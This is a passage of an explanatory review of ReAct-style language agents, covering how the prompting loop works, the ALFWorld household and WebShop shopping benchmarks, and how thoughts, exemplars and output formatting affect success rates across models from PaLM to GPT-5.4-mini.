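# ReAct-style language agents in household and shopping tasks: how they work and why they fail over long sequences of actions

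## How a ReAct agent works and how it is tested

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is a prompting method that lets a large language model carry out a task in many small steps. The model writes a short note about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and continues from there. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *ReAct* and tested it on question answering, fact-checking and two simulated environments, a household called ALFWorld and an online shop called WebShop. Their best prompt solved 71% of the ALFWorld tasks, and the method solved 40% of the WebShop tasks.

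Researchers still use both environments and the ReAct method. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the ReAct-style loop as "widely adopted" and test much newer models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, in the same household and shopping environments.

### The loop

A ReAct agent has two parts. The *base model* is the language model, a program that takes a text and continues it. The *scaffold* is everything around the model: the prompt, the memory and the control program that passes text between the model and the environment. The base model only produces lines of text. The scaffold routes each line, so the model never acts on the environment directly.

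One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the *context*, which holds the prompt, the task and everything that has happened so far in the attempt.
2. The base model continues the context with one new line.
3. If the line is a *thought* (text the agent writes for itself, which the ALFWorld prompts mark with "think:"), the scaffold adds it to the context. Nothing in the environment changes.
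4. If the line is an *action*, the scaffold passes it to the environment as a command. The environment returns an *observation*, a sentence or a page of text describing the result, and the scaffold adds both to the context.
5. The loop starts again, until the agent finishes the task or runs out of its *step budget*, the number of actions allowed before the attempt counts as failed.

The full record of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The prompt contains one or more *exemplars*, which are trajectories of solved tasks with human-written thoughts, and the model picks up the format and style of reasoning from them. Yao and colleagues used two exemplars per household task and one for the shop. They kept the model's weights frozen, so the agent loses anything it finds out during an attempt unless it is in the context.

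The original ReAct prompts for question answering put a thought before every action. Household and shopping tasks can take many actions, most of them routine, so the examples in those prompts show thoughts only at key points, and the model chooses when to write one.

A ReAct agent receives an observation after every action, but this is also a design choice. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that issue up to eight commands before observing again. Observing less often saves calls to an expensive model, but the agent's picture of the world can become inaccurate between observations.

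### The same loop in symbols

At step $t$ the agent has the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. A *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action, given that context. In a ReAct agent the policy is simply the prompted language model.

Without thoughts, the agent picks from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands to the environment. ReAct enlarges this set to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text. A thought $\hat{a}_t \in \mathcal{L}$ only extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$ and brings back no information. (In the published prompts, a thought does get the reply "OK.", but this only keeps the transcript alternating between actions and replies.) An ordinary command also produces a new observation,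 so the command and the observation are both added to the context.

$\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, so this action space would be terrible for an agent learning from scratch. Even the commands alone are hard to produce by chance. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) puts the probability of randomly producing a grammatical and valid command of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$. A pretrained language model avoids this problem because it already assigns most of the probability to sensible sentences.

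Researchers model the environment as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The environment has a true state $s_t$, which actions change according to fixed rules, and the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of that state. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, the text describing a closed fridge is the same whether or not there is an egg inside. The agent's *belief state* is what it takes to be true based on its observations so far. Classical planning programs for such problems keep an explicit probability for every possible state and update it after each observation. A ReAct agent keeps no such probabilities. Its belief state is implicit in the transcript, so researchers have to infer it from the agent's thoughts and what it does next.

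### ALFWorld, the household

ALFWorld combines two older systems, ALFRED and TextWorld. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test in which simulated robots follow household instructions by looking at camera images. TextWorld is an engine for text adventure games. Shridhar and colleagues rewrote ALFRED's scenes as text games so that an agent could learn a chore in text, with less computation, and then perform it in the visual simulator. Research on ReAct agents mostly uses only the text games.

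*OPEx* (2024) lists seven task types in ALFRED. ALFWorld keeps six, dropping the one that involves stacking objects in portable containers. It also leaves out every task that requires slicing.

| Task type | Example of a goal | What it takes besides finding the object | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | carry it to the right place | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | switch on a lamp while holding the object | 18 |
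| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put in the drawer | wash it at a sink or basin, then place it | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put on the coffee table | heat it in a microwave, then place it | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | cool it in a fridge, then place it | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | put two pencils in the drawer | place one, then find and place another | 17 |

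The last column adds up to 134 tasks, the set used for most published ALFWorld results. These tasks take place in rooms that do not appear in the 3,553 training tasks. Another 140 "seen" tasks reuse training rooms with the objects moved around. Whether the rooms are new matters much less for a frozen model that has only read two exemplars than it did for agents trained on the rooms, but Yao and colleagues used only the 134 unseen tasks so that they could compare their agent with the earlier, trained ones.

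Each game opens with a sentence that lists the room's *receptacles*, the furniture and appliances that can hold things. Each receptacle has a number, as in cabinet 1, cabinet 2 and drawer 1. The opening doesn't list their contents, so the agent must go to a countertop to see what is on it, and must go to a fridge and open it to see what is inside. Searching can take a while, since one room in the published walkthroughs has 21 drawers.

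The engine that produces the text stores the true state as a list of facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, a player stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside. Opening the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open", and the mug appears in an observation only after this change.

The commands follow a small number of templates. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its household agent ten of them:

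- go to a place, and look
- take an object from a receptacle, and put it on one
- open, close and toggle
- heat, cool and clean an object with the right appliance

The original game also has "inventory", which reports what the agent is carrying, and "examine". Some commands, such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", cover what a robot in the visual simulator would do in several moves.

Li and colleagues counted 5,698 distinct commands across the training games, all made by filling in ten templates with objects and numbers. Only a fraction of these are *admissible* at any moment, meaning that the environment will accept and carry them out in its present state. The environment must also recognize the wording. The table of commands in *ALFWorld* lists "toggle" for switching on a lamp, but the walkthrough in the same paper has "use desklamp 1". The game engine can supply a list of admissible commands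 at each step, but the original ReAct prompts do not include one, so the model has to come up with a working command itself.

Many commands also have *preconditions*, facts that must hold before the action can work, and the agent isn't told what they are. In a failed run that Yao and colleagues reproduce, an agent without thoughts picks up a knife, walks to a countertop and types the command to clean the knife with the sink. The game prints "Nothing happens." because the agent should have gone to the sink first. The agent then walks to another countertop, tries to pick up a second knife and gets the same message because it can carry only one object.

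The environment replies "Nothing happens." to every command that fails or leaves the state unchanged. The agent gets this same reply whether it misspelled a name, tried to use an object in another corner of the room, or had not met a precondition. A command that changes nothing is called a *no-op*, and it still uses up a step.

An episode ends when the agent meets every condition of the goal or reaches the step limit. Shridhar and colleagues set the limit at 50 commands when they trained their own agent; the ALFWorld code that Li and colleagues print allows 150. The usual measure is the *success rate*, the share of attempts that meet every condition of the task. If the task is "put a hot potato on the countertop", an agent that heats the potato but never puts it down scores zero, just like one that never finds it. The visual version also has a measure that gives partial credit. It splits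 this task into three conditions and gives a third of the credit for putting any potato on the countertop, hot or cold. ReAct results on the text game do not use this measure.

### WebShop, the online shop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated shop with 1,181,436 fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food products scraped from amazon.com. Crowd workers looked at individual products and wrote 12,087 instructions in ordinary language that should lead a shopper to those products. The instructions average about 16 words. One example is a request for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rainy weather, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars.

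WebShop has four types of page: a search page, a list of results, a page for each item, and further pages with an item's details. The agent can only type a query on the search page, and on the others it can only click buttons to open a product, choose a size or color, read the description, turn to the next page of results, go back, or buy. Buying ends the episode, so the agent can't undo a wrong purchase, whereas an ALFWorld agent that puts a knife in the wrong drawer can usually take it out again.

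Here too the agent sees only part of the state. The shop has more than a million products, and the agent reads one page at a time. The shop also stores attributes for each product that the page never shows as such. For the sneaker, the scoring program checks for "waterproof" and "soft sole", although the customer mentioned "rain" and "puffy soles".

When the agent buys a product, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that reflects how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the product meets. The *average score* is the mean reward times 100, while the *success rate* counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. Any product that meets all the requirements counts as a success, even if it isn't the one the crowd worker was looking at.

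The two numbers can lie far apart, as the first results show:

| Shopper | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: search the instruction, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Best trained agent of 2022 | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

A rule that involves no understanding of the request earns almost half of the available score. An agent with a score in the sixties still gets seven out of ten purchases wrong in some respect, so the score makes it seem more competent than it is. For a customer who asked for a specific size, the success rate is surely more relevant than the score. Yao and colleagues note that the task takes patience and consistency, which some of their crowd workers lacked, so the human results are not an upper limit on performance.

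### One household task from start to finish

An agent in either environment must do four things. It must infer the goal by turning the instruction into conditions that have to hold at the end. It must track the state, meaning where things are, what it is holding, and what it has already done. It must also infer the preconditions of each step and choose an admissible action, worded so that the environment accepts it.

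All four appear in a successful trajectory published by Yao and colleagues. The task is to put a clean knife on a countertop in a kitchen with 25 receptacles. The table paraphrases the thoughts and groups the routine commands.

| What the agent writes | What the environment returns | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Thought: find a knife, take it, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | OK. | Inferring the goal: "clean" becomes something to do |
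| Thought: a knife is likely in a cabinet, a drawer, on a countertop and so on; start with cabinet 1 | OK. | Tracking state: a first guess at what it cannot see |
| Goes to six cabinets and three drawers in turn | A bowl, a bottle and a mug; the other six are closed | Tracking state: which places it has visited |
| Goes to countertops 1 and 2 | Knife 1 is on countertop 2 | Tracking state: the guess gives way to a fact |
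| Thought: knife found, take it next | OK. | Inferring preconditions: it must hold the knife to clean it |
| take knife 1 from countertop 2 | The knife is in hand | Choosing an admissible action: right verb, object, number and place |
| Thought: knife taken, go to the sink and clean it | OK. | Inferring preconditions: it must be at the sink |
| go to sinkbasin 1 | A fork, a lettuce and a spatula | Choosing an admissible action |
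| clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The knife is clean | Choosing an admissible action |
| Thought: knife cleaned, put it on countertop 1 | OK. | Tracking state: one condition met, one to go |
| Goes to countertop 1 and puts the knife there | The knife is on the countertop | Inferring the goal: any countertop will do |

The labels overlap somewhat, because a single thought often serves two functions. "Knife taken, go to the sink" both records progress and supplies a precondition. The labels are still useful because an agent can fail at one function while succeeding at the others. In the failed run with the two knives, the agent found and took a knife but failed at the precondition for cleaning.

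The successful run also involved a flawed search. The agent planned to check the likely places one by one, but it moved on from six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. If the knife had been in any of those, the agent would have missed it. It succeeded because the knife happened to be in the open. In a success rate, this run counts the same as a careful search.

### What "long-horizon" means here

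Researchers have not agreed on how many steps make a task long-horizon. In work on these two environments, the term usually means that a task takes tens of steps that depend on one another and gives a reward only at the end.

A "step" does not always mean the same thing in the literature. ALFRED's 8,055 expert demonstrations average 50 steps each, a figure that *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023) repeats, but those steps are robot movements such as a turn or a pace forward. In ALFWorld, one "go to" command covers a whole walk across the room. The knife task above took 16 commands and five thoughts, but Yao and colleagues say that a household task can take even an expert policy more than 50 steps. Shopping can be much shorter. In the WebShop example in their prompt, the agent buys a deodorant in five actions. Shopping takes longer when the first product is wrong and the agent has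 to go back, compare and search again.

Long tasks are harder because each step depends on earlier ones. The agent cannot clean the knife before it has reached the sink, and going to the sink is pointless before it has the knife. Suppose an agent gets each command right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error. It would complete a 16-command task 44% of the time and a 50-command task about 8% of the time. Real agents can do better than this because they recover from some errors, but they can also do worse because their errors are not independent. An agent that has misjudged its situation tends to go on misjudging it. The agent with two knives, for example, repeated the same cycle of useless commands until the transcript ended.

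Longer tasks are not necessarily harder, though. Li and colleagues also tested their agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and it did worse on the short tasks (44.9%) than on the long ones (57.4%). The two groups contained different tasks and had different budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

ALFWorld gives the agent a reward only at the end of a task. When the agent cleans a knife, the game returns "You clean the knife" even if the task is to heat a potato, so the message doesn't indicate whether the action helped. A failed attempt scores zero whether the agent misread the instruction in its first thought or ran out of steps on the way to the right countertop, and only the trajectory can show which happened.

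## What the thoughts and the examples in the prompt contribute

A ReAct agent gets its method from the prompt, which contains solved tasks that include thoughts. Either the thoughts or the examples could therefore explain an agent's success. Yao and colleagues attributed much of it to the thoughts. Later experiments suggest that older models relied more on the examples, and that small formatting details can matter more than both.

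### How the prompt is written

Yao and colleagues wrote separate prompts for the six household task types. For each type, they picked three tasks at random from the training set and added thoughts to a correct trajectory for each task. Each prompt contains two of these three trajectories. An agent that has to heat a mug therefore reads two examples of heating something, and the scaffold needs the task type before the agent starts so that it can select the matching prompt.

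The thoughts in these exemplars do four things. In a task to put a spray bottle on a toilet, they look like this:

- **Splitting the goal:** find and take a spray bottle, then put it on the toilet.
- **Guessing where an object is:** it is probably in a cabinet, on the countertop or in one of a few other places, so check them one by one.
- **Marking progress:** the spray bottle has turned up.
- **Naming the next subgoal:** take it.

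The last two usually share a line.

*Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) describes a scaffold that starts the prompt with a sentence stating that the task is to interact with a household and that two examples follow. The scaffold then adds the two examples, the words "Here is the task.", a description of the room, the goal and a ">" symbol. The model continues the text from there, and the scaffold keeps only the first line, which it treats as either a thought or a command.

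This prompt has no list of commands, no game rules and no format instructions, so the model has to infer them from the two examples.

### The 2022 experiment

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that is no longer available. For each task type, they made six prompts, one from each ordered pair of three trajectories, and ran all six. For comparison, they deleted the thoughts from the same trajectories to prompt an agent that only acts.

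The ReAct paper also tested a more restricted, feedback-style kind of thought, modeled on an earlier robot-control method called Inner Monologue. In these thoughts, the agent could break down the current goal and state the current subgoal, but it could not say when a subgoal was complete, work out the next one, or guess where an object might be.

| Prompt | ALFWorld, best of six | ALFWorld, average | WebShop success |
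|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45% | not given | 30.1% |
| Feedback-style thoughts | 53% | 48% | not tested |
| ReAct | 71% | 57% | 40.0% |
| Human experts | not tested | not tested | 59.6% |

ReAct beat the actions-only agent in all six pairings, by a relative 33% to 90%. The actions-only agent tended to lose track of the state or fail to split the goal into steps. The agent with feedback-style thoughts often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal, and it had trouble working out where to look for things. So the content of the thoughts seems to matter, not just their presence.

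In WebShop, tested on 500 instructions, the thoughts helped the agent match a request to the options on a messy product page, for example by noting that an ottoman came in a suitable size and color. Human experts still did much better, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

Yao and colleagues also edited an agent's thoughts by hand in one failing household run. They removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then finished the task. This is only one example, but it shows directly that the text of a thought can change what the agent does next.

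The variation between prompts makes the case for thoughts weaker than the headline result suggests, which was 71% of tasks solved with thoughts and 45% without. The worst ReAct prompt solved 48% of the tasks and the best solved 71%, though both had good human-written thoughts and examples of the right type. Swapping or reordering the examples thus made almost as much difference as removing the thoughts.

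The scores by task type don't average out to the totals, apparently because they use the best prompt for each type separately. Weighted by the number of tasks, they average about 64% for the actions-only agent and 76% for ReAct. Picking the best prompt for each type therefore shrinks ReAct's advantage from 26 points to about 12.

### Moving the thoughts and emptying them

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested which parts of the ReAct prompt mattered. They changed only the examples in the prompt and kept the test tasks and the simulator the same. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on all 134 household tasks, but GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on only 60 tasks to save money.

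The table gives success rates in percent for the most informative variations.

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Renamed objects | One exemplar of another type | Both of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4, older version | not given | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
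| GPT-4, newer version | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 6.6 |

The "all thoughts at the start" variant merges the thoughts in each exemplar into one long thought before the first command. The merged thought still gives the whole plan, but it can't mention where the object turned up. All four OpenAI models did better this way. Claude's score fell by under seven points, which could easily be noise, since a score near 50% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points.

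One of their examples shows how a thought in the middle of a task can do harm. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent found the pencil but rejected the first shelf because it was empty. The next shelf had a mug on it, so the agent decided to look for an empty one. It continued like this until it failed. The agent that had done all its thinking at the start completed the task by putting the pencil on a shelf.

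This result is evidence against the claim that thoughts must alternate with actions, at least in ALFWorld, but not against using thoughts at all, since the agent still writes a plan. Bhambri and colleagues note that the change is possible only because nothing in ALFWorld moves unless the agent moves it. In a home where other people move things, a plan written at the first step could quickly go out of date.

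The placebo test replaced every thought in the exemplars with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". Agents copy the kind of thought they see in the exemplars, so this also removed useful thoughts from the test runs. Three of the five models did slightly better with the placebo than with real thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts is not what makes ReAct work.

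That conclusion seems too strong for the paper's own numbers. Only GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude did better with ReAct than with actions alone, and both got worse with the placebo. Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, well below its score without any thoughts. The models that gained nothing from real thoughts were among those that lost nothing with the placebo. A fairer reading is that only some models benefit from thoughts, and that those models do use the content of the thoughts.

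Two further variations added failed commands to the exemplars. In one, the demonstrator tries two commands that don't work and gets "Nothing happens." each time. This raised the newer GPT-4's score from 26.7% to 60%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%. But the exemplar printed for this test also has no thoughts, so the gains may come partly from removing them. GPT-4 scored higher, 70%, with neither thoughts nor failures. In the other variation, the exemplars also explain why each command failed, and GPT-4 scored only 36.6%.

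Bhambri and colleagues also checked what agents did right after writing a thought. The next command was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct, about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller Claude model. So even after a sensible thought, an agent could still write an unusable command. However, they give no rate for commands that don't follow a thought, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the thoughts made things worse. Haiku never wrote correct commands in any of their tasks, with or without thoughts.

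### Changing the examples

The largest drops came when Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt. With two examples from another type of task, every model scored below 10%, and Claude fell from 56.6% to 6.6%. The same change lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 46.6% to 10.4% when all the thoughts were placed at the start.

They see this as evidence that the models imitate a similar example instead of reasoning about the task. All the tasks take place in the same kind of household and use mostly the same commands, so an agent that understood the examples should also be able to do a different chore.

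There is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. Bhambri and colleagues paired the task types arbitrarily, as follows:

| Task to solve | Exemplars in the prompt | Command missing from the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Examine in Light | put |
| Examine in Light | Clean & Place | use (for the lamp) |
| Clean & Place | Cool & Place | clean |
| Heat & Place | Pick & Place | heat |
| Cool & Place | Pick Two & Place | cool |
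| Pick Two & Place | Heat & Place | none |

In five of the six pairings, the examples don't show a command that the agent needs, and the prompt doesn't list the commands anywhere else. An agent, like a human player, could understand that it must heat the potato and still not guess that the command is "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". The test therefore measures both how well the agent transfers a plan to a new task and how well it guesses the wording of a command.

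In another test, GPT-3.5 Instruct received exemplars in which the agent moves one object, then had to move two. Success fell from 52% to 9%, even though the exemplars contain every command the agent needs and it only has to do the same thing twice. Success also fell, from 18% to 0%, when the model received heating exemplars for a plain pick-and-place task, which is a shorter version of the heating routine. Missing vocabulary can't explain these drops, so they are the study's best evidence that the model was following the example too closely. However, they come from a single model of the GPT-3.5 generation.

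The renaming test is harder to interpret. Bhambri and colleagues replaced names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", but kept the original names in the test tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped from 27.6% to 1.6%. But the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the printed exemplar, "open" became "oballpointpen", apparently because it contains "pen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". An agent that copied this exemplar would issue an invalid command whenever it tried to open a fridge. Claude and GPT-3.5 Instruct still lost only a few points, which suggests that they could work around the errors. Because of these errors, the drops in the other models can't be attributed to the synonyms alone.

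One matching exemplar was often enough. With one exemplar of the right type and one of the wrong type, Claude scored 60% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score hardly changed, but GPT-3.5 Instruct fell to 17.9%. A prompt with one exemplar of each of the six types worked about as well as the original for the models that could fit it in their context. Bhambri and colleagues always put the matching exemplar last in this prompt because that order worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone building an agent for a few known chores can therefore cover them all in one prompt. This gets expensive as the list grows, and it does not protect against a chore that nobody anticipated.

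Exemplars also teach the agent how to search. Claude and both GPT-3.5 models did worse with exemplars in which the demonstrator walked straight to the object, as if it already knew the location, than with exemplars in which it searched the room. The two versions of GPT-4 did about twice as well with the direct exemplars as with the searching ones. No single style of exemplar seems to be best for every model.

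In WebShop, Bhambri and colleagues found success rates of 8% or less for every model and almost every prompt, compared with PaLM's 40% in 2022. They suggest this is because their randomly chosen test instructions had less in common with the exemplar. But Yao and colleagues also used one exemplar for 500 different instructions, so this explanation is unconvincing. Since nearly every purchase failed, differences of two or three points between prompts are weak evidence about what thoughts contribute.

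*ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also reports low scores in the shop. With ReAct, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded on 8% of 100 instructions. Its average score was 20.1, less than half of what an agent gets by searching for the instruction and buying the first result. With a score that low, the agent probably often failed to complete a purchase.

### Why GPT-4o scored both zero and 85%

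Bhambri and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model released in 2024. It solved none of the household tasks with any of their prompts, including the one without thoughts. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model solved 85.1% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct.

The household tasks were the same, so the difference must lie in the prompt and the program around the model. Bhambri and colleagues report that after a failed command, GPT-4o explained why the command had failed instead of writing the next one. When it did write a command, it put a justification in front of it. The game can't interpret such a line, so nothing happens, and the model then has another failure to explain.

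OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a chat model, to answer people, and an explanation is a reasonable answer to someone who reports that something didn't work. The original ReAct prompt was designed for a model that only continues a text, and in a transcript, the text that follows ">" is a command. The prompt includes no statement that a chat model's reply will go straight into a game.

The prompt used by Kim and colleagues tells the model to think about its current condition, plan ahead and then output an action. Its example labels every thought "Thought:" and every command "Action:", so a program can find the command even when an explanation comes before it. This fixes the problem that Bhambri and colleagues describe.

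The number of exemplars can't account for the gap, because Kim and colleagues gave the model only one, while Bhambri and colleagues gave it two. The only household exemplar in Kim and colleagues' appendix is the spray bottle task, which involves no heating, cooling or cleaning. If they used it for all six task types, as the appendix suggests, GPT-4o solved most tasks with an exemplar of the wrong type, unlike the older models, whose performance collapsed.

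The prompt may have helped in other ways. Kim and colleagues took their ReAct instruction from earlier work by Song and colleagues. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) follows the same work for its prompt format and includes the valid actions in the prompt, because this changes success rates by roughly 10% to 20%. A list of commands would supply much of what a mismatched exemplar leaves out, but it could not on its own raise the success rate from zero to 85% if the scaffold still could not handle explanations.

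Dongre and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the original design of two exemplars of the matching type, in six permutations, and it averaged 79.4%. GPT-4o can therefore work with ReAct exemplars of the original kind, and its score of zero with Bhambri and colleagues' scaffold reflects how that scaffold handled its replies.

Bhambri and colleagues had already met this problem with Claude, when all three sizes scored 0% with the original prompt. After they added an instruction to give one action at a time without extra information, the two larger sizes began to work, but the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. They left it out for the GPT models, and they chose not to write a more forgiving parser for GPT-4o because the other models didn't get one. This is consistent in one sense, but it means that GPT-4o's 0% measures whether its output happened to match a format the prompt didn't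 state.

Similar doubts apply to Bhambri and colleagues' GPT-4 results. They report 26.7% with ReAct and 70% without thoughts, while *SOP-Agent* (2025) reports 84.3% for GPT-4 with exemplars generated by ReAct's official evaluation script. If GPT-4 also had trouble with the format, exemplars full of prose may have led it to write more prose where the game required a command. Thoughts would then look harmful when the real problem was the parser. This explanation is only a guess, but a gap of almost 60 points between two studies with much the same prompts suggests that the 26.7% is a poor measure of GPT-4's ability to use thoughts.

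### Choosing exemplars while the agent works

If exemplars matter so much, choosing them more carefully may help. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this at every step. An agent looking for a mug might see an example of a good search, and once it has the mug, an example of using a microwave.

They first collect a pool of successful trajectories by running an agent on a small set of tasks, which they keep out of the test. For each candidate exemplar $d_i$, they define the transferable knowledge $K_i$ as the part that is useful beyond its own task. The ideal exemplar at step $t$ has the lowest value of

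$$J_i = I(d_i; K_i) - \beta\, I(K_i; A_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the agent's next action, $\beta$ is a positive weight and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term penalizes details that belong only to the example. The second rewards knowledge that helps to predict the next action.

Nobody can calculate this directly, since the next action is what the agent is trying to find. Wang and colleagues make two simplifications. They treat the first term as equal for all exemplars, and they let a small language model summarize the useful knowledge in the agent's current context, $K_t$, as a stand-in for the next action. The rule then becomes

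$$d^\star = \arg\max_{d}\ \mathrm{sim}(K_d, K_t).$$

The scaffold picks the example whose summary most resembles the summary of the current situation. This criterion provably lowers an upper bound on the error that comes from moving to new tasks. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee fewer errors, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

| How the scaffold chose exemplars | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
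|---|---|---|
| Fixed exemplars (ReAct) | 57.5% | 28.0% |
| By similarity, once per task (KATE) | 58.2% | 30.5% |
| By a trained selector, once per task (EPR) | 60.3% | 30.1% |
| By DICE, once per task | 61.2% | 31.3% |
| By DICE, at every step | 67.9% | 35.0% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same selection rule and differ only in timing. Choosing examples again at every step added 6.7 points in the household tasks and 3.7 in the shopping tasks. The biggest gain over fixed examples was in tasks with two objects, where success rose from 23.5% to 47.1%. Those tasks change halfway through, when the agent has to start searching again.

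The size of the gain over plain ReAct is less certain. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their ReAct scores for the six task types are all within two points of the averages that Yao and colleagues got from PaLM. Such a close match would be surprising for two different models. Bhambri and colleagues got only 27.6% from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ReAct.

DICE supports Bhambri and colleagues' view that the choice of exemplar has a large effect. It also suggests that it is more useful to judge similarity by the agent's current step than by the chore. An exemplar from a different chore can help if it shows that step, while one from the same chore may be of little use at that moment. Wang and colleagues tested this on only one model, which is now old.

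### What holds for newer models

Thoughts seem to help stronger models less than they helped PaLM. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 76.1% of the household tasks without thoughts, nine points lower than with ReAct. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), the same model scored 78.4% without thoughts and 80.6% with them, a difference of three tasks out of 134. Nearly all of the benefit was in heating tasks, where success rose from 52.2% to 73.9%. Success fell slightly in cleaning, cooling and lamp tasks.

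The finding that thoughts need not alternate with actions has also held up on GPT-4o. When Kim and colleagues let it plan once, before its first action, it solved 85.8% of the tasks, about the same as with ReAct. Many of today's models also reason internally before they reply. Removing the written thoughts from the prompt doesn't remove that reasoning, so a comparison with an "actions-only" agent no longer shows the effect of reasoning as clearly as it did in 2022.

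Newer models may also be less sensitive to the choice of exemplars, as long as the exemplars are of the right type. PaLM's best prompt beat its average by 14 points, while GPT-4o's beat its average by 1.2 points in Dongre and colleagues' test, which had the same design. It is unclear whether today's best models would still do badly with exemplars of the wrong type. The severe drops in performance all come from models released by early 2024, and most of them involve missing commands.

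ReAct agents still have trouble with format, however. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 because both models wrote malformed commands and got stuck repeating them. A third model, Qwen3-235B, worked with ReAct but solved only 61% of the tasks, compared with 89% to 97% using three other methods. The model's own limits therefore do not explain its low score with ReAct.

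An even odder result appears in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), published in October. GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct solved 38.8% of the household tasks, about half of what the older GPT-4o managed elsewhere. The breakdown by task type is very uneven:

| Task type | GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct |
|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 95.8% |
| Pick Two & Place | 70.6% |
| Heat & Place | 69.6% |
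| Cool & Place | 4.8% |
| Clean & Place | 0% |
| Examine in Light | 0% |

A model that can find two objects and put them both away should be able to wash one, and GPT-5.4-mini completed 67.7% of the cleaning tasks with another method in the same study. If the agent didn't know the right command for some chores, as with Bhambri and colleagues' mismatched exemplars, we would expect it to fail those chores completely and score almost perfectly on others. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but a transcript could. If the agent brings the knife to the sink and then tries several wordings of "wash the knife", it has understood the chore and needs an exemplar or a list of commands. If it never goes to the sink, the problem is in its plan.

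## Working out what the instruction requires

The agent never sees the conditions that the game will check, so it must first infer them from the instruction. It usually does this in its first thought, and a mistake there can make the run fail even if every later command works.

### From a sentence to a checklist

Most ALFWorld instructions specify an object, a number, a destination and sometimes a change to the object. For "put a cool apple on the countertop", the checklist looks like this:

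| Item | Condition | Observation that confirms it | How an agent can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | It is an apple | The game reports that the agent picked up an apple | It can't find an apple and takes a tomato |
| Number | One apple is enough | One apple reaches the countertop | It moves everything that fits the description |
| Change | The agent has cooled this apple | The game reports that the agent cooled it | It leaves out the cooling, or counts it as done when it isn't |
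| Destination | The apple is on a countertop at the end | The game reports that the agent put it there | It stops while the apple is still in its hand |

All the conditions have to hold for the same object at the same time. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was in the garbage can from the start, but it was cold. The agent spent over 40 steps reopening the same fridge and drawers before it looked in the garbage can.

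ALFWorld checks only these items. A person given the same request would also assume the fridge door should end up closed. An agent can leave it open and still succeed, so a success rate in ALFWorld is very weak evidence of whether the agent meets unstated conditions.

### Taking the wrong object

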